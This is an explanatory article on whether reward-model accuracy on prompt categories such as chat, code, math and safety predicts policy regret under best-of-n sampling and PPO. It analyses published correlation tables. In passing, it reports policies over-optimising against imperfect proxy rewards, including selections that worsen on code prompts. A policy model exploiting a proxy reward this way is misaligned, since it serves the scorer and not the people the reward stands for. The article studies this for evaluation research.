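# Reward-model accuracy by prompt category as a predictor of policy regret

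## What do accuracy, category and regret mean here?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people would probably like better. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model by sampling its responses and rating them with the reward model. Researchers call the language model being optimised the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

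Training a policy is expensive, so developers would like to know beforehand whether a given reward model will produce a good one. They usually check the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, which is often broken down by type of prompt, such as chat, code, math and safety. There is only limited and mixed evidence that accuracy in a category predicts how well the policy will do in it, so a team building a coding assistant can't assume that the reward model with the best code score is the best choice. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the one direct test, and found that category scores corresponded to category results when the reward model was used for best-of-n sampling but not when it was used for PPO.

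### Learning scores from pairs

The raw material of a reward model is a set of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, and marks the better one. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns such verdicts into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their strengths:

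```
P(y1 beats y2 | x) = exp(r(x,y1)) / [exp(r(x,y1)) + exp(r(x,y2))]
                   = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(x,y1) - r(x,y2))))
```

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%.

To learn r, developers typically copy a language model and swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe. They then adjust the parameters to make this loss small over all the training pairs:

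```
loss = average of log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) - r(x, chosen)))
```

The loss falls as the chosen response's score increases relative to the rejected one's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, points out that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. A raw score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, which matters for the definition of regret below.

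Developers train a reward model to rank existing responses in pairs, but then use it to train a policy that produces new ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies.

### Accuracy and its chance levels

Accuracy is the share of response pairs outside the training data for which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. The size of the difference between the scores doesn't matter, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 5. A reward model that scored at random would reach 50%.

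What counts as "better" depends on the test set. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on older sets of human preferences has a ceiling of 60 to 70% because the annotators disagree. For RewardBench, they instead looked for pairs in which one response is worse for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a factual error, and verified them by hand.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) changed the format. Most of its test items have one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct response highest. Random guessing succeeds on 25% of these items. A model fails an item if it scores even one incorrect response above the correct one, so 60% in this format is a far better result than 60% on pairs.

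### Prompt categories

Benchmark authors sort their prompts into labelled groups and report accuracy on each. RewardBench has sections for Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning, plus a collection of older test sets. Wen and colleagues split Reasoning into Code and Math, which gives the five categories in the table below.

| Category | Pairs in RewardBench | What usually separates the two responses | Example prompt |
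|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A good answer against one from a weaker model, or one with a much lower rating | Count how often three given words occur in a paragraph about the Amazon |
| ChatHard | 456 | An answer to the question against a fluent answer to a slightly different one | Give the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945 |
| Code | 984 | A working program against one with a bug | Write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list |
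| Math | 447 | A correct solution against an incorrect one | Say what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80° |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or a helpful answer against a needless refusal | Explain how best to describe an assassination in a novel |

The Chat and Safety examples come from RewardBench. The ChatHard and Math examples come from the domains that Malik and colleagues built as successors to those categories. The Code example is invented, but of the same type.

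Separate scores are useful because a reward model can be much more accurate in some categories than in others. Lambert and colleagues found that Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on Chat but 57.2% on Chat Hard. RM-Mistral-7B scored above 90% in all six programming languages but 60.2% on math, a gap that is not visible in a single Reasoning score.

However, a single category can also mix different kinds of prompts. Safety includes 250 prompts that only sound dangerous, like the one about the novel, where the better response is the helpful one. One reward model in the same results (beaver-7b-v1.0-cost) was right on at least 99% of pairs in three subsets where refusing is correct, but on only 35.2% of these harmless prompts. The labels can also be disputed. In the Chat example, the word "Amazon" occurs seven times in the paragraph, but the chosen answer gives two and the rejected answer gives one.

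There is no agreed list of categories, so "code accuracy" on one benchmark may have no counterpart on another. RM-Bench (2024) has Chat, Code, Math and Safety. RewardBench 2 has six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties (questions with several right answers, which have their own scoring rule).

### Best-of-n, PPO and the KL penalty

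Best-of-n sampling is the simpler way to use a reward model. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the response with the highest score. If n is 4 and the scores are 0.3, 1.9, -0.5 and 1.2, the user gets the second response. The language model's parameters don't change, so the choice on one prompt doesn't affect any other prompt. The method also returns only responses that the original model could have written by itself.

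Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy's parameters. In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes the responses that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how far a single update may shift these probabilities. Many small updates can still add up, and the policy may end up writing responses that the original model would almost never have produced. The policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update from a math prompt can change its answers to chat prompts.

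The usual brake on PPO is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π₀: it is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), and it is zero when the two are identical. With the penalty, PPO maximises

```
average of r(x,y)  -  β · KL(π || π₀)
```

where β sets the strength of the brake. Lambert's reason for wanting one is that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and optimisation against a proxy is prone to overshoot. Practice varies. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main PPO runs, while Wen and colleagues set it to zero in their main experiments, so the two sets of results come from different regimes. Best-of-n has a brake built in, because n itself limits the movement: by the formula that Wen and colleagues use, the divergence is log n - (n-1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16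 with natural logarithms.

### Regret and the normalised drop ratio

Policy regret is the reward that a developer loses by optimising a policy against an imperfect reward model instead of the true reward. Measuring it requires scoring millions of responses with the true reward, which is impractical with human judges. Wen and colleagues therefore follow earlier work and use a second reward model as the true reward. Its score is the *gold reward*, r\*, and the imperfect model under test is the *proxy*. Regret measured this way depends on the gold model's scores, which may differ from human judgements. J(π) denotes the expected gold reward of a policy π, the average of r\*(x,y) over prompts x and the policy's responses y.

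The formal definition of Wen and colleagues considers all policies within a fixed KL divergence of the starting policy, and places π on a scale between the best and the worst of them:

```
regret(π) = [J(best) - J(π)] / [J(best) - J(worst)]
```

Zero means that π is as good as the best policy within reach. In practice nobody can find the best and worst policies, and it is hard to hold the divergence at a chosen value. The authors therefore estimate regret with a quantity they call the normalised drop ratio (NDR). They optimise the same starting policy twice with identical settings, once against the proxy and once against the gold reward, and compare the gains:

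```
NDR = [J(proxy-trained) - J(start)] / [J(gold-trained) - J(start)]
```

(The sentence under this formula in the paper assigns the two trained policies the other way round, evidently a slip.)

Suppose the starting policy has an expected gold reward of 1.0, the gold-trained policy 3.0 and the proxy-trained policy 2.5. The available gain is 2.0 and training against the proxy achieved 1.5, so NDR is 0.75 and a quarter of the available gain is lost. An NDR of 1 means no loss, and a negative value means optimisation made the policy worse than it was at the start. Values above 1 are possible because training against the gold reward may not find the best policy.

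NDR uses subtraction and division because the zero and scale of reward scores are arbitrary. Adding a constant to the gold reward raises all three values of J equally, so the constant cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying the gold reward by 2 doubles both gains, so their ratio doesn't change. Researchers can therefore compare NDR values across gold models whose scores run on different scales.

To get the NDR of a single category, keep the same three policies and average over that category's prompts only:

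```
J_c(π) = average of r*(x,y) over prompts x in category c
NDR_c  = [J_c(proxy-trained) - J_c(start)] / [J_c(gold-trained) - J_c(start)]
```

An overall NDR can hide a bad category. Suppose the numbers above are for Code, and that on Chat the starting average is 2.0, the gold-trained policy reaches 2.5 and the proxy-trained policy falls to 1.9. Chat then has an NDR of -0.2. With equally many prompts in each category, the combined averages are 1.5, 2.75 and 2.2, so the overall NDR is 0.56 even though the policy got worse at chat. NDR is also more sensitive to error in categories where the gold-trained policy gains less. An error of 0.1 in the proxy-trained policy's average changes the NDR by 0.2 on Chat, where the gold-trained policy gained only 0.5, compared with 0.05 on Code.

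Wen and colleagues correlate accuracy with NDR, which goes up as regret goes down, so a positive correlation in their results means that regret tends to be lower when accuracy is higher. Their statement that accuracy "is positively related to policy regret" is confusing because, taken literally, it would mean the opposite.

### What "predicts" means

Most of the evidence is a correlation across a set of reward models. Researchers measure each model's accuracy, optimise a policy against it, and check whether accuracy is correlated with the policy's regret. The Spearman coefficient is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves. It is 1 when the two rankings agree exactly, -1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

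Suppose five reward models, A to E, have accuracies of 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70% and NDRs of 0.80, 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.55. They rank A, B, C, D, E by accuracy and B, A, C, E, D by NDR, so four models differ by one position between the two rankings. Without ties, the coefficient equals 1 - 6S/(m(m²-1)), where m is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S is 4, so the coefficient is 1 - 24/120 = 0.8.

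With a coefficient of 0.8, the more accurate of two reward models usually trains the better policy. The coefficient doesn't measure how good that policy will be, since it would still be 0.8 if every NDR in the example were 0.5 lower.

The *matched* correlation measures whether reward models that rank higher on a category's accuracy also rank higher on that category's NDR. A high matched correlation isn't enough to make category scores informative, because a reward model that is good overall will tend to have high accuracy and high NDR in every category. Code accuracy may well correlate with Chat NDR too, which is an *unmatched* correlation. If Code accuracy contains information specific to code, it should rank the reward models by Code NDR better than Chat or Safety accuracy does.

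## What happened when accuracy and regret were compared category by category?

The direct test of category scores is in a paper by Wen and colleagues, released in October 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its PPO results come from ten training runs, too few for firm conclusions.

### Ten reward models and 90 pairs

Wen and colleagues collected 112,400 comparisons from eight public preference datasets. Most of this was general assistant data, and two of the datasets also covered harmlessness. They made ten versions of the training set, flipping a different share of the labels in each, and trained one reward model on each version. All ten models started from Llama-3-instruct-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. The more labels they flipped, the more often the reward model learned to prefer the worse response.

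The noisier versions include the flips from the cleaner ones, so a version with 5% of its labels flipped and one with 15% flipped disagree on only 10% of the labels. The ten reward models therefore form a scale from clean to noisy, and neighbours on the scale were trained on nearly the same data.

Each of the ten reward models serves in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 pairs. Suppose model 3 is gold and model 7 is the proxy. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which both models score the same response higher. For the NDR, model 3 scores the policies optimised against each model. Swapping the two models' roles leaves the accuracy unchanged but changes the NDR, because model 7 then scores the policies.

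Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with another reward model, the gold model, rather than with the hand-checked labels in RewardBench. The gold model was sometimes trained on many wrong labels, but its preferences still count as the truth.

The policy also starts from Llama-3-instruct-8B. The 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench served both to measure accuracy and to optimise the policies. For best-of-n, all ten reward models scored 1,280 responses to each prompt, about 35 million scores in total. This is a lot of optimisation for best-of-n. By the formula in the previous section, the KL divergence is about 6.2 at n = 1,280, compared with 1.8 at n = 16.

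For PPO, they trained one policy against each reward model, on prompts from all categories together and with no KL penalty. They don't report how far these policies moved from the starting point, so the two methods may differ in how hard they optimised as well as in how they work.

### The overall correlation

Across all prompts, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and NDR was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because reward models with almost the same accuracy could still produce policies with very different regret, though a coefficient of 0.75 wouldn't usually count as weak. They expected the correlation to be lower for PPO, since best-of-n is a more local and stable way to optimise.

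They also report the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is closer to the decision a developer has to make. For each gold model, they take the most accurate proxy and rank its policy by NDR against the other proxies' policies. First place scores 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3, and so on, and the MRR is the average score over the gold models. Picking among the nine proxies at random would average 0.31. Picking the most accurate one averaged 0.633 under best-of-n and 0.517 under PPO, which is better than chance, but it often missed the best policy.

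### The two category tables

The paper then splits the prompts into the five categories and correlates accuracy on each category with NDR on every category. In the table below, rows show the category used for NDR and columns show the category used for accuracy. Correlations where the two categories match are in bold.

Best-of-n sampling (Spearman correlation):

| NDR on | Chat accuracy | ChatHard accuracy | Code accuracy | Math accuracy | Safety accuracy |
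|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | **0.529** | 0.682 | 0.573 | 0.557 | 0.657 |
| ChatHard | 0.493 | **0.682** | 0.583 | 0.538 | 0.655 |
| Code | 0.504 | 0.634 | **0.717** | 0.456 | 0.646 |
| Math | 0.288 | 0.343 | 0.244 | **0.610** | 0.282 |
| Safety | 0.515 | 0.705 | 0.521 | 0.497 | **0.687** |

PPO (Spearman correlation):

| NDR on | Chat accuracy | ChatHard accuracy | Code accuracy | Math accuracy | Safety accuracy |
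|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | **0.349** | 0.500 | 0.441 | 0.192 | 0.611 |
| ChatHard | 0.314 | **0.484** | 0.434 | 0.202 | 0.576 |
| Code | 0.384 | 0.450 | **0.527** | 0.371 | 0.459 |
| Math | 0.185 | 0.275 | 0.238 | **0.145** | 0.313 |
| Safety | 0.359 | 0.521 | 0.442 | 0.332 | **0.533** |

A developer who wants a good coding policy can use the Code row to compare how well accuracy in each category predicts Code NDR. Under best-of-n, Code accuracy has the highest correlation with Code NDR, at 0.717, followed by Safety accuracy at 0.646. Code accuracy is therefore the best basis for choosing a reward model, though Safety accuracy would do nearly as well. Each column shows how well accuracy in one category predicts NDR across all categories. Code accuracy predicts Code NDR better than it predicts NDR in any other category.

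Under best-of-n, the matched correlation is the highest in three of the five rows and four of the five columns. If the categories carried no information of their own, it would typically be the highest in one row and one column. Under PPO, it is the highest in two rows and one column, which is close to that baseline.

Math under best-of-n is the clearest case of a category's accuracy predicting its own regret. Math accuracy has a correlation of 0.610 with Math NDR, compared with 0.244 to 0.343 for accuracy on the other four categories. Under PPO, the correlation for Math accuracy falls to 0.145, the lowest in its row. Chat accuracy predicts Chat NDR poorly under both methods. It is the worst of the five predictors under best-of-n, and under PPO its correlation of 0.349 is far below the 0.611 for Safety accuracy. Code is the only category whose accuracy, under PPO, remains the best predictor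 of its own NDR and also predicts that NDR better than it predicts any other category's, with a correlation of 0.527.

Under best-of-n, the matched correlations, where accuracy and regret are for the same category, average 0.645 and the unmatched ones 0.519, a difference of 0.126 (the averages here and below are calculated from the two tables). Under PPO, the averages are 0.408 and 0.380, a difference of 0.028. Each row and column contributes one matched cell and four unmatched ones, so a category that is hard to predict in general, or a score that predicts well in general, doesn't distort the comparison.

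Wen and colleagues see no category-by-category match between reward-model accuracy and policy regret under PPO, and they suggest that different types of prompts may influence each other during training. In their conference slides, they state the match only for best-of-n.

### How much of the difference is due to math

The categories differ greatly, which the averages do not show. For each row, the table below gives the matched correlation minus the mean of the other four. A positive number means the category's own score was a better predictor than a typical score from another category.

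| NDR on | Advantage under best-of-n | Advantage under PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | -0.09 | -0.09 |
| ChatHard | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Code | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Math | +0.32 | -0.11 |
| Safety | +0.13 | +0.12 |

In four of the five rows, switching from best-of-n to PPO barely changes the advantage or reduces it a little. Only Math goes from a large advantage to a disadvantage, so the results don't show that PPO broke the link between category accuracy and category results everywhere.

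Even outside math, matching the accuracy category to the NDR category helps little under PPO. Safety's advantage of +0.12 arises mainly because the four alternatives include Chat and Math accuracy, which predict little of anything under PPO. ChatHard accuracy correlates with Safety NDR almost as strongly (0.521) as Safety accuracy does (0.533). When math is removed from both the rows and the columns, the matched advantage is 0.02 under PPO and 0.06 under best-of-n, so much of the best-of-n advantage also comes from math.

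Under PPO, Safety accuracy is the best predictor in every category except Code. Using it for all five categories gives an average correlation of 0.498, compared with 0.408 for using each category's own score. This comparison is biased in favor of Safety, because one can only pick it after seeing the results. Under best-of-n, the matching scores average 0.645, which is higher than the 0.609 average for the best single score, ChatHard. The tables don't show how well overall accuracy predicts each category's NDR, which would be a more useful comparison because overall accuracy is the obvious alternative to a category score.

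### One source of error for every category

The ten reward models differ by design only in how many of their training labels the authors flipped. The flipping affects chat, code, math and safety together, so a proxy with a noise level close to the gold model's will tend to agree with it and train a similar policy in every category.

The unmatched correlations are therefore higher than they would be for a more varied set of reward models. Category scores can add something only if the ten models also differ in small ways particular to each one. For example, the training run with 10% flipped labels might by chance have produced a model that scores code slightly more accurately.

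Reward models that developers choose between are much less uniform. In the results of Lambert and colleagues, Starchat2-15b scored 65.8% on Safety and 81.6% on Reasoning, while reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct scored 86.7% on Safety and 73.9% on Reasoning, so the two categories rank these models in opposite orders. With many such reversals, a category score could contain much more information that the other scores lack, and the matched advantage might be larger under both methods.

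This makes the small PPO advantage a weak argument against category scores in general. It doesn't explain why the advantage was larger under best-of-n, because the reward models were the same in both cases. PPO may add noise to the results, which would hide small differences between reward models. Interference between categories, which the paper suggests, could also explain the gap. Running PPO on the prompts of a single category would help to tell these explanations apart, but the paper reports no such run.

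The test pairs in the category tables also seem to differ from those in RewardBench. According to the appendix, the authors kept the prompts fixed for this experiment and sampled different responses to them 64 times. A ChatHard comparison would then pair two sampled answers to a ChatHard prompt, without the fluent but off-topic answer that makes the RewardBench pair hard. The result is about categories of prompts and may not carry over to the category scores on the RewardBench leaderboard, which come from carefully chosen pairs.

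Sampling the responses also changes the overall correlations slightly. Across all prompts, they ranged from 0.64 to 0.70 for best-of-n and from 0.53 to 0.65 for PPO, depending on which model wrote the responses. The matched average is at the bottom of this range for best-of-n (0.645) but well below it for PPO (0.408). So under PPO, results on one category were harder to predict than results on all prompts, even with the matching score. This could be because a category has fewer prompts to average over, although best-of-n had the same prompts and its correlation fell much less.

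### Ten PPO runs

The paper gives a margin of error for each cell of the category tables, mostly between 0.04 and 0.12. These margins come from the 64 rounds of sampling responses for the accuracy test, so they measure how much a correlation would change if the test used other responses to the same prompts. They don't include the effect of repeating the PPO runs with another random seed or of training another ten reward models.

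The 90 pairs come from only ten PPO policies. Each policy appears in 18 pairs, nine times as the proxy-trained policy and nine times as the gold-trained benchmark, so one unusually good or bad run affects a fifth of the data.

By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a Spearman correlation of 0.5 would run from about 0.3 to 0.6 with 90 independent observations, and from about -0.2 to 0.9 with ten. The uncertainty in this experiment lies somewhere between the two, because the pairs overlap. Comparisons between two cells of the same table are more precise, since the cells share the same policies and much of the same random variation. Even so, the difference between 0.533 and 0.521 in the Safety row is meaningless, and the true average PPO advantage could easily be zero or several times the measured 0.028.

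The paper reports two different overall Spearman correlations for PPO without a KL penalty. The main results give 0.610, while a later appendix table gives 0.484 for what should be the same reward models and the same penalty of zero. Wen and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. If it comes from repeating the PPO runs, a repeat can move the overall correlation by 0.126, which is as much as the entire matched advantage under best-of-n. It might instead come from some other change in the setup. Either way, small differences in the PPO table are unreliable.

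NDR also exaggerates small differences in reward when the gold-trained policy improves only slightly. If that policy's reward rises from 1.0 to only 1.1 on some category, two proxy-trained policies with rewards of 1.02 and 1.08 have NDRs of 0.2 and 0.8. The first looks like a failure and the second like a success, although their rewards differ by only 0.06.

Spearman correlation uses only ranks, which limits the effect of small denominators. For one gold model, the gain in the denominator is the same for all nine proxies, so a small positive gain spreads their NDRs out without changing their order. If training against the gold reward makes the policy worse, the denominator is negative and the order reverses. When the correlation is calculated over pairs with different gold models, the pairs with small denominators take up the top and bottom of the ranking, whatever their accuracy. The paper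 doesn't specify whether the correlation was pooled over all 90 pairs or averaged over gold models, but it does report that PPO produced more extreme NDR values than best-of-n.

This offers another explanation for the math result. Under PPO, no accuracy score has a correlation above 0.313 with Math NDR, as one would expect if Math NDR were mostly noise. Math accuracy would then fail as a predictor because there was little to predict. The gold-trained policies' gains on each category would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report them.

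Noise in Math NDR can't be the whole explanation, though, because Math accuracy also became a worse predictor of results on other categories. Its correlation with Chat NDR was 0.557 under best-of-n but 0.192 under PPO. This drop could be chance, since the same ten policies determine every cell.

### Adding a KL penalty

Most developers who use PPO also limit how far it changes the policy, so the authors repeated the overall comparison with four values of the KL penalty.

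| KL penalty (β) | Spearman | Pearson | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.698 | 0.516 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.669 | 0.746 | 0.396 |
| 0.10 | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.375 |

The Spearman correlation rises from 0.484 without a penalty to 0.669 with a penalty of 0.05, then drops slightly. At 0.5, training could collapse. Wen and colleagues think a moderate penalty keeps PPO closer to its starting point, so the reward model's errors better predict the outcome. When the penalty is too large, it dominates the later part of training and prevents further gains in reward, so chance has more influence on which policy performs best.

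The MRR, by contrast, falls with every increase in the penalty. At a penalty of 0.10 it is 0.375, not far above the 0.31 of a random choice. Accuracy was better at ordering the reward models as a whole but worse at finding the one that trained the best policy. This can happen because the Spearman coefficient rises when accuracy separates poor reward models from decent ones, while the MRR depends mostly on the top few places. For a developer who has already ruled out the poor reward models, the MRR is more relevant. However, it averages only one result per gold model, and moving a single policy from first to second place lowers it by 0.05.

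All of these figures are for the five categories combined. Malik and colleagues did not publish category tables for PPO with a penalty, so their experiment doesn't show whether the category match returns when PPO stays closer to the starting policy. This matters because the category table describes PPO at a setting where even the overall correlation was 0.484 in one version of the results. With a penalty of 0.05, which they used in their main runs, the overall correlation was in the same range as for best-of-n with sampled responses.

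### Other reward models and later tests

In an appendix, the authors tried two other ways of producing reward models of different quality. One set came from Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the other, they divided the training data into ten parts and trained the first reward model on one part, the second on two, and so on up to all ten. Accuracy correlated much less with regret in the set with different amounts of data. The authors suggest this is because those reward models differed too little in accuracy to leave much to rank.

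Both sets would have been useful for the category question. Small and large language models may well differ more in math and code than in chat, so their category profiles would be less uniform than those of ten models with different amounts of label noise. But the authors tested both sets only with best-of-n and didn't split the results by category. The same is true of their check with publicly available reward models, in which each model chose the best of 32 responses and GPT-4o graded the choices on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. RewardBench scores and MT-Bench grades were positively correlated, again with large differences between reward models of similar accuracy.

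No one appears to have repeated the category test since. Several later papers compare benchmark accuracy with the results of optimised policies, but they report only overall figures. Some of them suggest that the correlations in the flipped-label experiment are somewhat high.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, avoid two of the weaknesses described above. They used 13 existing reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2, and they repeated every training run three times and averaged the results. They trained four language models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, using RLOO, which like PPO updates the policy's parameters to raise the reward. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward model. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain in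 gold reward stayed below 0.4 for all four language models and was negative in some settings. The trends were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, and when a GPT model judged the policies.

This is lower than both figures for PPO without a penalty in the flipped-label experiment (0.484 and 0.610). The studies used different algorithms, prompts and language models, so one can't attribute the gap to a single cause. Still, one would expect such a gap if reward models that differ only in label noise are unusually easy to rank.

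The rankings from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, also correlated weakly with policy results, with Spearman coefficients of 0.257 for best-of-n and 0.371 for PPO. Two other benchmarks of personal preferences had coefficients between 0.03 and 0.14. All the coefficients are multiples of 1/35, which fits a comparison of six reward models. With so few models, even 0.371 could be due to chance, and the higher figure for PPO isn't good evidence against the finding that PPO results are harder to predict.

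A more accurate type of reward model also sometimes trains a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models that generate text to give their verdict. Those that reasoned before answering did better on a fixed test than those that answered directly, but they usually trained worse policies. Some reward models from the middle of training also produced better policies than the finished versions. Malik and colleagues found reward models that did well on their benchmark and under best-of-n but fell behind under PPO.

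Shang and colleagues could repeat the category test with the same kind of experiment they have already run. They have varied reward models, repeated runs and gold-reward gains for each of them. They would also need prompts with category labels, and enough prompts in each category to distinguish the gains from noise.

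## Do other benchmarks show that category scores predict category results?

RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations, which both used more varied reward models than Wen and colleagues did, suggest that accuracy on a category predicts best-of-n results on that category. Neither benchmark shows whether this holds for PPO. One team trained policies with PPO but published only their average results, and the other used a different training method and measured only overall human preference.

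### Best-of-n on new prompts

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard test sets. Each reward model picked one response per prompt, and the researchers graded it as the language model's only answer. The test sets cover school and competition math (GSM8K and MATH), Python programming (HumanEval+), precise instructions (IFEval), factual questions (PopQA), reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2).

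Reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average results. The benchmark shares no prompts with 20 widely used test sets, so accuracy on one set of prompts predicted results on another. The flipped-label experiment, by contrast, measured both on the same prompts.

They also correlated each of the six domains with each of the seven test sets. Math accuracy predicted results on GSM8K and MATH especially well, as a category score should, but it predicted results on HumanEval+, a coding test, especially well too, so its predictive value isn't specific to math. Factuality had the highest correlation with results of any domain, which they attribute to the usefulness of spotting false statements in many kinds of task. Focus and Ties had lower correlations, but none of the test sets measures those skills directly.

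Instruction following fits the pattern less well. RewardBench 2 has a domain for it, but IFEval was one of the two test sets that the benchmark predicted less well. The other was PopQA, which seems to match the Factuality domain. Results on these two test sets also correlated less with results on the others, so they may depend on separate skills or just be noisier.

The strength of these correlations depends on which language model writes the responses. Malik and colleagues tried three stronger models, but a larger share of each model's 16 responses was correct, so the reward model's choice among them made less difference. Results on the different test sets then stopped correlating. They kept the weaker model for this reason, so the 0.87 figure was obtained under favourable conditions.

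### A category table with nine different reward models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Half of the benchmark uses five test sets with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (code) and IFEval. Four language models each wrote 32 responses per prompt, and the researchers mostly kept prompts on which 10% to 90% of the responses were correct. They then measured how often a reward model preferred a correct response to an incorrect one, and how well it chose among up to 32 responses in best-of-n sampling.

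They didn't correlate the two measurements category by category, but they published both for the nine reward models they later used for training, so anyone can compute the correlations. The table below gives the Pearson correlations across these nine models, which come from several developers. It has the same layout as the earlier category tables.

| Best-of-n results on | Knowledge accuracy | Math accuracy | Science accuracy | Code accuracy | Instruction accuracy |
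|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | **0.97** | 0.70 | 0.90 | -0.03 | 0.51 |
| Math | 0.86 | **0.92** | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Science | 0.86 | 0.56 | **0.92** | -0.03 | 0.43 |
| Code | -0.07 | 0.12 | -0.11 | **0.97** | -0.16 |
| Instructions | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 | -0.10 | **0.90** |

The matched correlation is the highest in every row and every column. Matched correlations average 0.94 and unmatched ones 0.34, a difference of 0.60. The same difference was 0.13 for best-of-n in the flipped-label experiment.

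Part of this large difference arises because the pairs for the accuracy score come from the same 32 responses that the reward model later chooses from, so a reward model that happens to misjudge those responses does badly on both measures. Accuracy on fresh math prompts would predict less well. The shared responses can't explain the low unmatched correlations, which occur because the nine reward models have different strengths, unlike ten copies of one model with different amounts of label noise.

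Code is the extreme case, since accuracy on it is almost unrelated to accuracy on anything else. InternLM2-7B-Reward was right on 73% of the math pairs, second only to a reward model ten times its size, but on only 44% of the code pairs, which is worse than guessing. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was right on 68% of the math pairs and 74% of the code pairs. A developer who used math accuracy to choose between these two for a coding assistant would pick the InternLM2 model, whose best-of-n score on code was 0.562, compared with 0.819 for the other. Frick and colleagues also found that many reward models over-optimised on the code prompts, meaning that the responses they selected got worse as the number of candidates grew.

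### PPO results that level off

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for PPO, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. They graded each trained policy by its average over nine test sets, where the starting policy scored 54.1. The table shows nine of the 17 reward models. "Tulu" and "Skywork" are collections of preference data, and the PPO prompts came from the Tulu collection.

| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
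|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B RL | Both | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
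| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

Nine reward models both started from a model related to the policy and were trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7 (the top score is 68.5 in the paper's main text), but after PPO all nine policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Two of these reward models were trained with the same recipe, and their policies differed by 0.8 points, so chance could account for most of the range. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result across the nine is -0.26, but the results vary so little that this shows only that the benchmark score didn't help predict them.

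Below that plateau, the score does matter. Three deliberately bad reward models scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 and led to PPO results of 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, respectively. Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark score correlates with the PPO result at 0.72, but leaving out the lowest-scoring model reduces the correlation to 0.21. For best-of-n, leaving it out reduces the correlation only from 0.92 to 0.87. (These correlations are calculated from the appendix.) For PPO, accuracy could therefore identify a terrible reward model but was little use for choosing among the rest.

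The plateau may be flatter because the paper reports each reward model's best intermediate checkpoint over a variety of settings. If a weak reward model improves the policy at first and harms it later, the reported result comes from before the harm.

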